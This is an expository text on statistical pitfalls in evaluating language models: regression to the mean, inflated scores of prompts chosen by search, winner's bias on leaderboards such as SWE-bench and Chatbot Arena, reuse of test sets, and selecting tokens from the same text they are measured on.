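The study reports that allowing for difficulty produced even more reliable changes, so this flaw may matter little overall. A check that shuffled the version labels was less reassuring, because Qwen's 306 improvements only just exceeded the shuffled results' 95th percentile of 299, and its 254 declines fell below it.

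### Relating change to the starting score

Researchers may also plot each item's change against its starting score to see whether weak items gained more. As with the neurons described earlier, noise in the starting score makes the slope negative even if nothing has changed. Fontanari and Santos (2025), in *When correcting for regression to the mean is worse than no correction*, give the slope to expect when the true change does not depend on the starting value:

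expected slope = reliability − 1.

The expected slope is −0.5 for single answers with a reliability of 0.5 and −0.03 for averages with a reliability of 0.97. A negative slope must be clearly steeper than the expected slope to be evidence that weak items gained more.

Fontanari and Santos work on biological data, where many researchers try to correct the measurements instead. They found that a popular correction by Berry and colleagues gives biased slopes and too many errors in hypothesis tests. Using it can be worse than making no correction. Blomqvist's method is unbiased in theory but very imprecise in small samples.

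Researchers can go wrong by treating the correlation between the first and second measurements as the reliability. In Fontanari and Santos's blood pressure example, the reliability is about 0.69, so the expected slope is −0.31. But people also respond differently to the treatment for reasons unrelated to their starting pressure, so Fontanari and Santos's formula gives a before-and-after correlation of only 0.59. A researcher who used 0.59 as the reliability would expect a slope of −0.41, and might mistake the difference between the two slopes for an effect of the treatment.

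Fontanari and Santos recommend not adjusting the data and instead testing whether the raw slope differs from reliability − 1. This requires a separate estimate of reliability, which biologists often lack. Evaluators of language models can usually get one by running the old model again.

The starting score can also limit how much change is possible, even without noise. Jenkins and Cardei (2026), in *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration*, asked seven models to forecast the answers to 40 yes-or-no questions, adding evidence in stages from none to a full briefing. They measured how quickly each forecast moved toward the truth. If a forecast never moves backward over the four levels, its slope per level can be at most

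0.4 × (1 − probability first given to the true outcome).

A model that starts at 50% can gain up to 20 points per level by this measure, but one that starts at 90% can gain only 4. Ranking models by slope can therefore place a model higher because its first forecast was poor.

Across the seven models, total change correlated with the starting forecast at −0.55. Jenkins and Cardei then used Oldham's method, which correlates the change with the average of the starting and final values. The correlation fell to −0.02, which they took as a sign that the original relationship was an artifact. But their Blomqvist correction, which removes the effect of measurement error, barely changed the slope, from −0.58 to −0.56. Measurement error made up only 4.1% of the variance in the starting forecasts, so it would produce a slope of only about −0.04 on its own.

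The two corrections give different results because Oldham's method effectively tests whether the starting and final values have the same spread. Fontanari and Santos show that the spreads can be equal even when low starters gain more. The larger gains bring the final values closer together, but random differences in how individuals respond can spread them out again by the same amount. The correlation of −0.02 therefore does not prove that the relationship was false. Generation noise is too small to have produced the relationship, but seven models are too few to tell whether the weaker forecasters really learned more from the evidence.

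## How much does the winning prompt's score overstate its quality?

Engineers often find a prompt by search. They write several candidates or have a language model write them. Then they score each one on a small set of questions, keep the best, and base new candidates on it. After many rounds, they have a winning prompt and the score they used to select it.

The winning prompt's score shows how well it did on the questions used in the search. Anyone who plans to use the prompt on new questions needs a different figure. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) defines this figure as the expected performance of the whole procedure on fresh data, which is the average score we would get if we repeatedly drew a new search set, ran the search again and tested its winner on new questions.

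Researchers had presented few-shot prompts, which include a handful of worked examples, as a way to do a task with very little labeled data. In *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (2021), an early warning about prompt choice, Ethan Perez, Douwe Kiela and Kyunghyun Cho pointed out that earlier studies had used many more labeled examples to choose the wording. When Perez and colleagues chose prompts using only the handful of examples, the results were barely better than picking a prompt at random.

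### A model that rewrites its own instructions

Hu and Tang had small Qwen models rewrite their own instructions for three tasks: sorting questions into 50 types (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types (Banking77), and solving grade-school math problems (GSM8K). Each search began with a one-sentence instruction, such as "Classify the question." In every generation, the model saw its current instruction and four of its mistakes, then wrote four rewrites. Under a rule called greedy acceptance, the best rewrite replaced the current instruction if it scored higher on the selection set, however small the difference.

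In some runs, Hu and Tang also scored every rewrite on 600 held-out questions. On TREC, 75% to 100% of first rewrites raised accuracy. After the first generation, only 4% to 39% of rewrites improved on the current instruction, depending on the model and task. The average rewrite lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 13.5 points. Stronger models did not write much better rewrites.

Hu and Tang fixed the design of their main study in advance and ran each setting eight times. They took the examples of mistakes from a separate pool, so the size of the selection set affected only the scoring. Each cell in the table gives the real gain in held-out accuracy, then the inflation of the final prompt's score, both in percentage points.

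| Model and task | 16 selection items | 64 items | 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, TREC | +13.7 / 17.3 | +18.5 / 8.0 | +24.2 / 1.4 |
| 7 billion parameters, TREC | +14.0 / 16.6 | +19.8 / 5.4 | +20.4 / 1.3 |
| 1.5 billion parameters, Banking77 | −0.6 / 13.2 | 0.0 / 5.3 | −0.5 / 2.7 |
| 1.5 billion parameters, GSM8K | +1.5 / 19.6 | −1.1 / 12.2 | +3.1 / 4.9 |

The final score was 13 to 20 points too high with 16 items and 1 to 5 points too high with 256. The score alone could not show whether the search had worked. It overstated a large real improvement on TREC, while on Banking77 scores on the 16 items rose by 12.5 points even though held-out accuracy fell slightly.

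A larger selection set also led to better prompts on TREC, but not clearly on GSM8K, where no version of the search gained more than 3.1 points.

### When the current prompt has been lucky

Hu and Tang scored every generation on the same selection set, as most such systems do, so any luck in the current prompt's score carries over into every later comparison. Suppose a prompt has a true accuracy of 60% but got 12 of the 16 selection items right. A rewrite with a true accuracy of 70% must get at least 13 right to replace it. If the two prompts' luck is independent, this will happen only about a quarter of the time. If both prompts answered 16 new questions, the rewrite would win about two-thirds of the time.

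Hu and Tang call this possible effect lock-in. It makes both good and harmful rewrites less likely to be accepted, so it may help when most rewrites are harmful.

Their results fit this account. With 16 items, the measured gain from a rewrite accepted in the first generation was 9.1 points too high on average. The excess was only 5.2 points when a rewrite replaced a prompt that had itself won on the same items, although their model predicts 9.7 for a fresh selection set. The measured gain is the difference between two scores, so the old prompt's luck cancels some of the new one's. The final prompt's luck still builds up over the run. Inflation relative to the starting prompt averaged 7.6 points in the first three generations and 13.6 in generations 11 to 20.

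It is less clear whether lock-in keeps out real improvements. In the larger and smaller models' runs with 256 selection items, only 1.7% of late rewrites beat the current prompt on the selection set, while 16% beat it on the held-out questions. But most of those 16% were ahead by less than 1.8 points, about the standard error of the held-out comparison, and only 2.3% were ahead by more.

Drawing a new selection set in each generation would stop old luck from affecting new comparisons, but it gives harmful rewrites repeated chances to look good. If all rewrites are equally harmful,

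expected loss per generation = harm done by a rewrite × probability of accepting one.

Suppose every rewrite lowers accuracy by 2 points, and noise makes a rewrite look better than the current prompt in 30% of generations. Accuracy then falls by 0.6 points per generation on average, or 12 points over 20 generations, although the search logs a gain every time the prompt changes.

Hu and Tang tested fresh selection sets in a small experiment on TREC, with 64 items and three runs. With fresh sets, the search accepted 33 rewrites instead of 16, but the real gain was 14.4 points instead of 21.3. Three runs are too few to be conclusive, and the search also had fewer usable rewrites to choose from in the runs with fresh sets.

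### Stricter rules for accepting a rewrite

An obvious remedy is to accept a rewrite only if its measured gain is large enough. The reliability formula given earlier shows how large. Let μ be the average true effect of a rewrite, s the standard deviation of those effects, and e the standard error of a measured gain. If the errors are independent, the expected true gain is positive only if

measured gain > −μ × e²/s².

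If the average rewrite lowers accuracy by 7 points, and if s is 7 and e is 8, then we should accept a rewrite only when it appears to gain at least about 9 points. Greedy acceptance uses a threshold of zero, which is right only when the average rewrite has no effect.

Hu and Tang tested a rule of this kind, using earlier runs to estimate μ and s. They also tested two rules that don't need these estimates. One accepted a rewrite only if it passed a significance test at the 5% level. The other chose the best rewrite on half of the selection set and accepted it only if it also beat the current prompt on the other half.

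The threshold rule worked for single decisions on fresh sets of 16 items. The average greedy decision lowered held-out accuracy by 0.47 points, and the threshold rule did 0.77 points better, mainly by accepting fewer rewrites.

But none of the three rules beat greedy acceptance over whole runs. With 16 items, the threshold rule finished 2.1 points behind it, with a 95% range from 4.3 points behind to 0.1 ahead. The rule that required a second win finished 1.6 points behind. The significance test accepted only three rewrites in 16 runs on TREC, so it missed 7.4 points of real gain with the smaller model and 12.3 with the larger one.

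Lock-in may explain why the advantage disappeared. If a current prompt that scored high by luck already makes rewrites harder to accept, greedy acceptance is stricter in practice than it looks. Hu and Tang did not isolate this cause. Even with the threshold rule, the final scores were unreliable, at 10 to 22 points above held-out accuracy.

Measuring the prompts on separate questions corrects the reported gain more directly. Hu and Tang scored only the starting prompt and the prompt near the end of the run on 64 questions that the search had never used. This took 128 evaluations, a tenth of the 1,280 that a search with 16 items used to score its rewrites. The new measurement removed the average bias and cut the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7. That error is still about as large as a typical gain, so detecting an improvement of a few points would take several hundred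 questions.

### Two widely used optimizers

Hu and Tang also tested two programs that engineers use to tune prompts. GEPA uses a language model to analyze a prompt's mistakes on small batches of questions and write a new version. It keeps a pool of candidates and returns the one that scores best on a validation set, which is its selection set. MIPROv2 starts with a fixed list of candidate instructions and uses the scores so far to decide which to try next.

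The table shows each search's apparent gain on its selection set and its actual gain on the 600 held-out questions, in percentage points. Some runs of the rewriting search started from a good instruction taken from an earlier run, because engineers often start from a prompt that already works.

| Search and starting prompt | Task | Apparent gain, 16 items | Real gain | Apparent gain, 256 items | Real gain |
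|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting, good start | TREC | +14.8 | −1.5 | +6.0 | +4.6 |
| Rewriting, good start | Banking77 | +11.7 | +0.2 | +3.6 | +2.0 |
| GEPA, one sentence | TREC | +45.0 | +18.5 | +17.0 | +19.0 |
| GEPA, one sentence | Banking77 | +22.5 | +3.7 | +4.5 | +0.8 |
| GEPA, good start | TREC | +25.0 | +1.6 | +3.0 | +0.8 |
| GEPA, good start | Banking77 | +25.0 | +4.1 | +3.7 | +1.9 |
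| MIPROv2, one sentence | TREC | +11.2 | +5.8 | +12.1 | +11.4 |
| MIPROv2, one sentence | Banking77 | +5.0 | −1.6 | +2.5 | +0.1 |

The scores were most misleading when the starting prompt was already good. With 16 items, GEPA appeared to gain 25 points on each task but really gained 1.6 on one and 4.1 on the other. The rewriting search appeared to gain more than 10 points on each task but really gained almost nothing. Hu and Tang added the second half of the rewriting runs after seeing the first, but the pattern was similar in both halves.

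A small selection set can still be good enough for the search. GEPA's real gains were no smaller with 16 items than with 256, because scoring each candidate took fewer evaluations, so it could try more of them. In the runs that started from a one-sentence prompt, the same number of evaluations gave it 91 candidates with 16 items and nine with 256. MIPROv2 considered almost the same candidates with either set, and on TREC the larger set helped it choose a better one. In three of its ten runs with 16 items, between six and nine candidates tied for first place, which left it little basis for choosing, and it returned the starting prompt.

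When the score of GEPA's winning prompt greatly overstated its quality, the excess was 1.1 to 1.9 times what the usual expected-maximum formula predicted, because GEPA had already used the validation set to decide which candidates entered its pool. These results concern the scores that GEPA uses to choose a prompt. Its developers report accuracy on separate test sets, so their published gains do not have this bias.

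### Prompts for labeling texts

People also tune prompts by hand. Social scientists increasingly use language models to label texts, for example to mark how specific a student's study goals are. They check the labels against a sample labeled by experts, read the cases where the model disagrees, and revise the prompt. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren, 2026) gives an example in which agreement with the experts was at first 0.22 on ten conversations, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. After several revisions, it reached 0.89.

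Some of that improvement may carry over to new conversations, because the model had been giving credit for goals that were measurable or practical but not specific, and a clearer definition could correct that error. The rest may come from fitting the prompt to those ten conversations, so Fang and colleagues advise against reporting agreement on texts used to revise the prompt.

They recommend dividing the labeled texts into three parts:

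1. Explore. Use 10% to 20% of the texts to read mistakes and revise prompts freely.
2. Select. Fix a list of candidate prompts, score them all on another 40% to 60%, and pick the best. Make no more changes after seeing these scores.
3. Evaluate. Score the chosen prompt on the remaining 20% to 30% and report that result.

However, expert labels are expensive, and this plan leaves few for the final measurement. A researcher with 200 labeled texts might have 50 left for it. At 85% accuracy, the standard error on 50 texts is about 5 percentage points, so the result would be imprecise, though unbiased.

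### Splitting the questions many times

Zhang and colleagues developed a method called SIREN that makes fuller use of the questions by splitting them repeatedly. It works as follows:

1. Finish the search and freeze a shortlist of prompts. Set aside a pool of questions that the search did not use.
2. Split the pool at random into a scoring part and a held-out part.
3. Score every shortlisted prompt on the scoring part, and give higher-scoring prompts more weight. The weights add up to 1.
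4. Score the same prompts on the held-out part, and use the weights to average these scores.
5. Repeat the split, ten times in the main experiments, and average the results.

The result estimates how well an engineer would do, on average, by picking one prompt at random from the shortlist with those weights. Each prompt's weight is proportional to

exp(score / τ),

where the score runs from 0 to 1 and τ controls how strongly the weights favor the leader. A small τ gives the leader nearly all the weight, while a large one makes the weights almost equal.

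Zhang and colleagues then use a bootstrap to estimate the uncertainty. A question can affect the result through both the held-out scores and the scores that set the weights. They calculate each question's total contribution, multiply the contributions by random numbers, and sum them. Doing this 2,000 times shows how much the result would vary with a different draw of questions, without rerunning the search.

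The first test of SIREN used 500 questions and simulated prompts that were all equally good. The highest-scoring of three prompts scored 1.5 points too high on average, and the highest-scoring of 50 scored 4 points too high. When one team tried 50 prompts and another tried three, the first team's winner had the higher score 94% of the time, although neither team had a better prompt. SIREN's estimates were within 0.4 points of the truth on average.

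Ordinary error bars do not correct the overstatement in the winner's score. In a similar simulation, Zhang and colleagues put a standard 95% interval around the best of 50 scores. The interval should contain the true value 95% of the time, but it did so only 49% of the time. Every miss was too high because the intervals, though wide enough, were centered on scores inflated by luck.

### Why near-ties make intervals too narrow

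Held-out questions remove the upward bias, but an interval can still be too narrow if the analyst picks a single winner in each split. Zhang and colleagues showed this with two simulated prompts. The problem arose when the prompts' true accuracies differed by about 4 to 5 points, because the winner often changed from one split to the next and each change moved the estimate. When the prompts were equally good, it made little difference which one won, and when one was much better, it almost always won.

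The bootstrap left out this source of variation because it is based on how the result responds to tiny changes in the scores. Such changes almost never alter which prompt comes first, so the calculation holds the winner fixed. The bootstrap underestimated the standard deviation by up to 15%, and the 95% intervals contained the true value as little as 89.8% of the time.

SIREN uses weights instead of picking a single winner. The weights change gradually as the scores change, so the bootstrap can measure their effect. The resulting intervals contained the true value between 93.7% and 96.0% of the time.

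### When tuning seems to beat the default

Zhang and colleagues also ran real prompt searches with eleven open-weight models. They used math and law questions from MMLU-Pro, two search methods, and four budgets ranging from 500,000 to 6.5 million tokens. In each of the 176 combinations, they compared the tuned result with a default prompt.

The choice of method sometimes reversed the conclusion. On math, with a budget of 1.5 million tokens, the model Yi-1.5 scored 19.6% with the default prompt and 21.4% with the best prompt on the shortlist, so tuning seemed to help. SIREN's estimate was 19.3%, which suggests that tuning slightly hurt performance.

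This reversal does not show that the winner was merely lucky, because SIREN's estimate is close to the average for the whole shortlist, which is lower than the best score. Zhang and colleagues set τ to 1 in these experiments, which makes the weights almost equal. If one prompt scores 20% and another scores 30%, the better one gets only 52.5% of the weight. When Zhang and colleagues picked a single winner on half of the pool and scored it on the other half, the winner averaged 21.1% over ten splits, still above the default. An engineer who planned to use only the best prompt would therefore have had good reason to choose the winner over the default.

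Luck is a more likely explanation for Mistral v0.3's result in the same experiment. Its best prompt scored 17.4%, compared with 16.9% for the default, but winners picked on one half of the pool averaged 16.3% on the other half. These differences are too small for us to be sure which prompt is better.

Over all 176 combinations, winners scored about 0.8 points lower when Zhang and colleagues measured them on the half not used to pick them. Some of this difference arises because the best prompt is harder to identify with only half a pool, so luck added no more than about 0.8 points to the winner's score on average. This is far less than Hu and Tang found with 16 items, as expected with larger pools. One of the law experiments, for example, used 1,001 questions.

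Zhang and colleagues also report that the winner's score was only 0.22 points too high as an estimate of how well a single winner would do. But they took each prompt's average in the observed table of results as its true accuracy, so any luck in the table counted as quality. The figure therefore does not measure how much of the winner's score came from luck that would not carry over to new questions.

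SIREN also keeps the shortlist fixed, so it doesn't account for the different prompts that a new search might produce. To see how much this mattered, Zhang and colleagues repeated a search on law questions ten times, using five sets of development questions. The winning prompts averaged 35.2% on separate questions, and SIREN's estimate from one run was 35.0%. The experiment was too small to show that the two figures agree to within one percentage point, the margin the researchers had set in advance.

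### Tuning settings other than the prompt

The same bias can affect any setting that engineers choose by its score. Zhang and colleagues tested this with temperature. They had Qwen3-8B write programs at 18 temperatures from 0.1 to 1.8, used 100 tasks to narrow these down to ten, and compared the ten on the other 64. They repeated this with many splits of the 164 tasks.

The best temperature's score on all 64 tasks was about 3 points higher than the average held-out score of temperatures picked on half of those tasks. As with the prompts, part of the difference comes from choosing with fewer tasks. Single splits had almost no bias on average relative to SIREN's standard of comparison, but the result of any one split typically differed from it by more than 4 points, because the split left only about 32 tasks for measurement.

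## How much does the top of a leaderboard overstate the leader?

A leaderboard ranks models by their scores on a shared test, so luck inflates the leader's score just as it inflates the score of a winning prompt. Luck also distorts the scores of lower-ranked models.

Suppose five models each have a true accuracy of 70%, and each answers 500 questions with independent luck. Sorted from highest to lowest, their scores will average about 72.4%, 71.0%, 70.0%, 69.0% and 67.6%, with the luckiest model first and the unluckiest last.

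Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, call this rank-induced bias, and it affects private tests too. On a real leaderboard, it raises scores at the top of each group of closely matched models and lowers them at the bottom, so even a fairly high-ranked model can have a score that is too low. When they ranked seven customer service agents on half of a test's tasks, the fourth-placed agent scored about 1.7 points lower on that half than on the other.

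A leaderboard overstates the leader most when models are nearly tied. Xu and colleagues simulated two models with true accuracies of 50% and 50.5% on 500 tasks. The worse model won 43% of the time, and the winner's score was about 1.2 points too high. When the better model's accuracy was 60%, it almost always won, and the winner's score was less than 0.01 points too high.

### Drawing fewer tasks than the test contains

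Xu and colleagues estimate the bias with a bootstrap, which treats the tasks in the test as a stand-in for all the tasks it could have included. They start with a table of results with a row per task and a column per model. They draw rows at random, allowing repeats, and rank the models on the drawn tasks. The model that comes first in a draw has usually been lucky in that draw, and the difference between its score there and its score on the full test measures that luck.

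The correction for rank k is

√(m/N) × average of (score in the draw − score on the full test).

N is the number of tasks in the test, and m is the number of rows in each draw. Both scores in a draw belong to the model that ranked kth in that draw, and the average covers all B draws. A small draw is noisier than the full test, so the factor √(m/N) scales the result down. Xu and colleagues used 5,000 draws of 268 rows each for a test of 500 tasks. They then subtracted the correction from the published score at rank k.

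An ordinary bootstrap draws as many rows as the test contains, and it underestimates the bias when models are tied. Suppose two models are equally good, but one leads by two points through luck. The table of results contains that accidental lead, so the same model wins most of the draws, as if it were really better. Smaller draws add more noise, which makes the winner depend less on the accidental lead. For two equally good models with independent normal errors, the average correction works out as

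true bias / √(1 + m/N).

The ordinary bootstrap therefore recovers only 71% of the bias, while draws of 268 from 500 tasks recover 81%. Even smaller draws would recover more, but they also hide real differences in accuracy. In the simulation with accuracies of 50% and 60%, where almost no correction was needed, draws of 268 tasks subtracted about 0.2 points and draws of 41 subtracted 0.8.

### Thirteen entries in the leading group

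Xu and colleagues applied the method to the February 2026 SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, which had 173 entries and 500 tasks. The correction lowered the scores of the two entries tied for first place from 79.2% to 78.3%.

The order at the top was also uncertain. The two leaders came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of the draws, and the third-placed entry in 26.4%. For each entry, Xu and colleagues found the range of ranks it held in at least 80% of the draws. They then grouped neighboring entries whose ranges all shared a rank. The leading group had 13 entries.

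The top score on this test rose 13 times during 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points, the estimated inflation of the 2026 leaders. A gain of less than a point over the previous record is weak evidence of a better agent. The seven increases could still reflect real improvements, because each previous record was probably inflated too, and some of the inflation cancels when one score is subtracted from the other.

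Xu and colleagues examined 14 tests. The correction to the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points and exceeded 1 point in seven tests. In 12 of the 14 tests, the leading group had more than one entry.

| Test | Tasks | Entries | Top score | Corrected | Leading group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 79.2% | 78.3% | 13 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 300 | 14 | 72.7% | 71.2% | 9 |
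| Tau2 Airline (customer service) | 50 | 7 | 69.0% | 65.9% | 5 |
| Tau2 Telecom (customer service) | 114 | 7 | 98.3% | 98.1% | 1 |
| LiveBench instruction following | 50 | 81 | 86.8% | 82.9% | 19 |
| WildBench (requests from real users) | 988 | 63 | 79.8% | 79.7% | 2 |

The two largest corrections were for tests with 50 tasks. Among closely matched models, halving the inflation takes about four times as many tasks. Xu and colleagues estimate that SWE-bench Verified would need about 2,500 tasks to reduce the expected inflation of first place to half a point.

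### Does the correction work?

To check the correction, Xu and colleagues split each test's tasks into random halves 200 times. They ranked the models and calculated the correction on one half, then scored the same models on the other. The correction reduced the average error in the top score across the 14 tests from 2.38 points to 0.73. For ranks two to five, it roughly halved the error. These errors are larger than those on the full leaderboards, because scores based on half as many tasks are noisier.

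The correction worked less consistently for individual tests and ranks. On LiveBench instruction following, the top score was 7.8 points too high before correction and still 3.2 points too high afterwards. On SWE-bench Verified, the correction nearly eliminated the error in the first-place score, but the second-place score went from 0.7 points too high to about 0.7 points too low.

Removing the bias leaves most of the random error. In a simulation with known true accuracies, based on SWE-bench Verified, the correction cut the average amount by which the winner's score overstated its true accuracy from 1.41 to 0.21 points. But the typical size of the error, counting both overestimates and underestimates, fell only from 1.97 to 1.55 points.

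The method assumes the tasks are independent draws from one population. But the tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from only 12 software projects, and an agent that does well on one task may also do well on others from the same project. When Xu and colleagues allowed results within a project to be correlated, the correction for first place hardly changed, but the group of entries that could be the best shrank from 13 to four. They treat this analysis as a stress test because there are so few projects. The size of the inflation is therefore better established than the size of the leading group.

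Their proof also assumes that models fall into groups of exactly equal ability with clear gaps between them. Real models don't fall into such groups, and the correction can be too large for a clear leader. The correction also requires scores that are unbiased before sorting. Bastani and colleagues note that simple averages meet this condition when comparing a fixed set of options, but scores from a biased grader do not.

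### Choosing a winner before publication

Xu and colleagues can correct only for the entries they can see. If a company tests many versions of a model and publishes only the best score, the losing versions are missing from the table of results.

This was the central complaint about Chatbot Arena in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025). On this website, people enter a prompt, compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The operators convert the votes into scores. A model that leads another by 100 points wins about 64% of the votes between them.

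Singh and colleagues collected data from the site between January and March 2025. They found that Meta had tested 27 private variants before releasing Llama 4, or 43 including those on the site's leaderboard for images. Google had tested ten. The companies did not have to publish all the results, so they could release whichever variant had scored highest.

Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of a small model, Aya-Vision-8B, to the site without telling the operators that they were the same. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them, though some of that gap may reflect a real difference in quality.

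LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* attributes the difference between the two copies to ordinary noise, because their error ranges overlapped. That is correct, but a company that publishes the higher of two noisy scores still benefits from the noise. The copies' error ranges were about ±21 points. If these are 95% ranges, the standard error is about 11 points, and by the formula given earlier, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 21 points too high.

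LMArena estimated the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. The two estimates are compatible, because error ranges as wide as those of the Aya copies imply fewer votes per model. Both are far below the largest figure from Singh and colleagues' simulation, a gain of about 100 points from testing ten variants. However, another passage in their paper gives a gain of about 50 points from testing 20.

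The operators' technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, objects that the simulation mixes two kinds of gain. Some variants really are better than others, and helping a company find its best one is part of a benchmark's purpose. Only the gain that comes from luck is an error. The note also argues that this error disappears as people cast new votes after the release. If the old votes still count, however, it shrinks gradually, and an excess of 11 points after 3,000 votes would still be nearly 7 points after another 2,000. LMArena promised that if a model's developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would label the model's score as provisional until the model had received 2,000 new votes.

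Readers cannot learn from new votes how many variants a company tried. In its first public reply, LMArena stressed that it published only the score of the model a company released. The software developer Simon Willison answered on his blog that this missed the point, since a company could test dozens of models and use their scores to choose which to release. Singh and colleagues want the site to publish every result, including those of private variants, and to limit how many variants a company can test at once, for example to three.

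The two sides also disagree about fairness. LMArena says that any developer may test as many variants as the site has room for, and that it published its policy in March 2024. Singh and colleagues say that only some companies knew about the practice, and they found no private tests by academic laboratories. They acknowledge that several of them worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

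### Years of testing on the same questions

Developers also reuse the same public tests for years. They build new models on ideas that raised earlier scores, so luck on a test can influence how they design models as well as which ones they publish. Statisticians call this adaptive reuse.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) shows how selecting and measuring on the same data can inflate accuracy. In an experiment with artificial data, the labels were random, so no program could be right more than 50% of the time on new data. But when an analyst used the held-out data to help choose which variables the program relied on, it scored over 63% on those same data.

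*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) showed how a contestant could exploit a leaderboard without knowing anything about the subject. Suppose a contest has 4,000 hidden yes-or-no answers. The contestant submits many sets of random guesses, discards those that score below 50%, and answers each question by majority vote among the rest. The remaining sets match the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages.

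With 500 random submissions, the final vote should score about 58% on the hidden answers, although it would be right only half the time on new questions. Reporting the best of the 500 would give only about 52%. If k submissions are fixed in advance and the test has n questions, the amount by which luck inflates the best score grows roughly in proportion to √(ln k / n). With this attack, the inflation grows much faster, in proportion to √(k/n).

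Blum and Hardt proposed a leaderboard that reveals a new score only if it beats the contestant's previous best by a clear margin. Their upper bound on the leaderboard's error grows very slowly with the number of submissions, but it is still conservative. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that keeping the error below one percentage point in the worst case would take about a million test questions. The paper reports no efficient attack that reaches this worst case.

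Real contestants seem to distort leaderboards much less. Blum and Hardt examined 1,785 submissions from 200 teams in a contest on Kaggle, a website for machine learning competitions, to predict the quality of photographs. Kaggle showed the teams their scores on 3,600 test cases during the contest and kept another 8,400 for the final ranking. The leading programs did slightly better on the hidden cases, by an amount chance could explain. They should have done worse if the teams had tuned them to quirks of the visible cases.

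*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs et al., 2019) made the same kind of comparison for more than a hundred Kaggle competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. The ImageNet replication by Recht and colleagues, described earlier, supports the same conclusion, because progress on the old images carried over to the new ones.

Blum and Hardt suggest one reason for these results. A developer who uses the test only to check whether a new model is clearly better than the last learns little about which models the test happens to favor by chance, much as if the leaderboard had hidden the small differences. The leading programs in the photo contest also tended to fail on the same cases, and any luck they shared would not have helped one beat another.

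These findings may not carry over to language models, because developers can now automate the search for improvements and many language tests have only a few hundred tasks. Contamination also makes the evidence harder to interpret. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Hugh Zhang and colleagues wrote new problems to match those in GSM8K. Some families of models did worse on the new problems, but many leading models did about equally well on both sets. The drops could reflect memorized questions as well as adaptive reuse, so they do not measure the effect of reuse alone.

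Developers can also train a model for the kind of question a test contains. Singh and colleagues trained versions of a model on the same amount of data but varied how much of it came from Chatbot Arena. When they raised that share from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test designed to resemble the site, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The model improved little on other tasks. LMArena objects that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed prompts and uses a language model as the judge, so the result may not apply to votes by people. A model trained this way really has become better at that kind of question, so its gain would remain on new questions of the same kind and is not a result of circular selection.

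## What happens when words or tokens are chosen from the text being measured?

Researchers often compare two bodies of text, such as human and machine writing or the output of two models, by searching for the words or tokens whose use differs most. If they then measure those differences on the same text, they will overestimate them. Large differences are more likely to arise by chance here than on a leaderboard, because a vocabulary contains tens of thousands of candidates and a leaderboard has at most a few hundred.

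### Twenty tokens that separate identical models

Suppose two copies of the same model each write 500 short texts. An analyst tracks 10,000 tokens, each with a 2% chance of appearing in any text, and keeps the 20 whose share of texts rose most from the first copy to the second.

If we treat the tokens as independent, the 10,000 differences roughly follow a normal curve centered on zero. The 20 selected tokens are the top 0.2%, which starts 2.88 standard errors above zero. Their average is

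height of the curve at the cutoff / share kept = 0.00634 / 0.002 ≈ 3.2 standard errors.

One standard error is 0.89 percentage points here, so the average selected token seems to rise by 2.8 points, from about 0.6% of the first copy's texts to 3.4% of the second's. About half of the second copy's texts contain at least one of the 20 tokens, compared with 11% of the first copy's. In new texts, the figure would be about 33% for both copies, so the tokens would not help the analyst tell them apart.

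In an ordinary significance test, the selected group would appear to be 14 standard errors above zero, because averaging 20 independent differences divides the standard error by √20. But the test assumes that the analyst chose the tokens before seeing the texts.

The false gap between the copies shrinks slowly with more text. Using 100 times as many texts, or 50,000 from each copy, would reduce it from 39 points to about 4.

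Real tokens are not independent. For example, a few extra texts about New York would make both "New" and "York" more frequent. This dependence usually makes the average shift somewhat smaller than 3.2 standard errors, but it means that 20 tokens may reflect only a few separate chance fluctuations.

The same bias can arise when an analyst selects tokens by how much their probability changed between two models, or by entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model was about the next token. The analyst can avoid it by using one set of texts to choose the tokens and another to measure them.

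### Estimating how many papers used a language model

Researchers have used word searches of this kind to estimate how many scientists write with language models. Some words suddenly became more common in scientific papers after ChatGPT was released in November 2022. In the first half of 2024, "delves" appeared in biomedical abstracts 28 times as often as expected from earlier trends.

Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, estimated that language models had processed at least 13.5% of biomedical abstracts from 2024. An earlier version of the study, *Delving into ChatGPT usage in academic writing through excess vocabulary* (2025), sets out the method. For each word, the researchers calculated

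frequency gap = observed share of abstracts with the word − expected share.

The expected share of abstracts containing "potential" in 2024 comes from extending a line through the shares for 2021 and 2022. The actual share was 4.5 percentage points higher. If the word's use would otherwise have followed that line, a language model must have processed at least 4.5% of the abstracts. The share processed by a model could be much higher, because a model can rewrite an abstract without adding "potential".

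A group of words can give a higher bound. The researchers counted abstracts that contained at least one word from a group, and subtracted the share they expected from earlier years. They built two groups for the earlier version:

- The first had 222 rarer words. They tried different limits on how common a word could be and kept the limit that gave the largest gap, which was 11.1 points.
- The second had ten common words, including "crucial", "insights" and "notably". They picked these by hand to make the combined gap as large as possible, and it came to 11.0 points.

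The match between the two groups does not rule out inflation from selection, because both groups were chosen for their large gaps in the same 2024 abstracts. The paper described the match as independent confirmation because the groups had no words in common. The highest of many lower bounds would be safe to report if there were no noise, but noise can push it above the true value.

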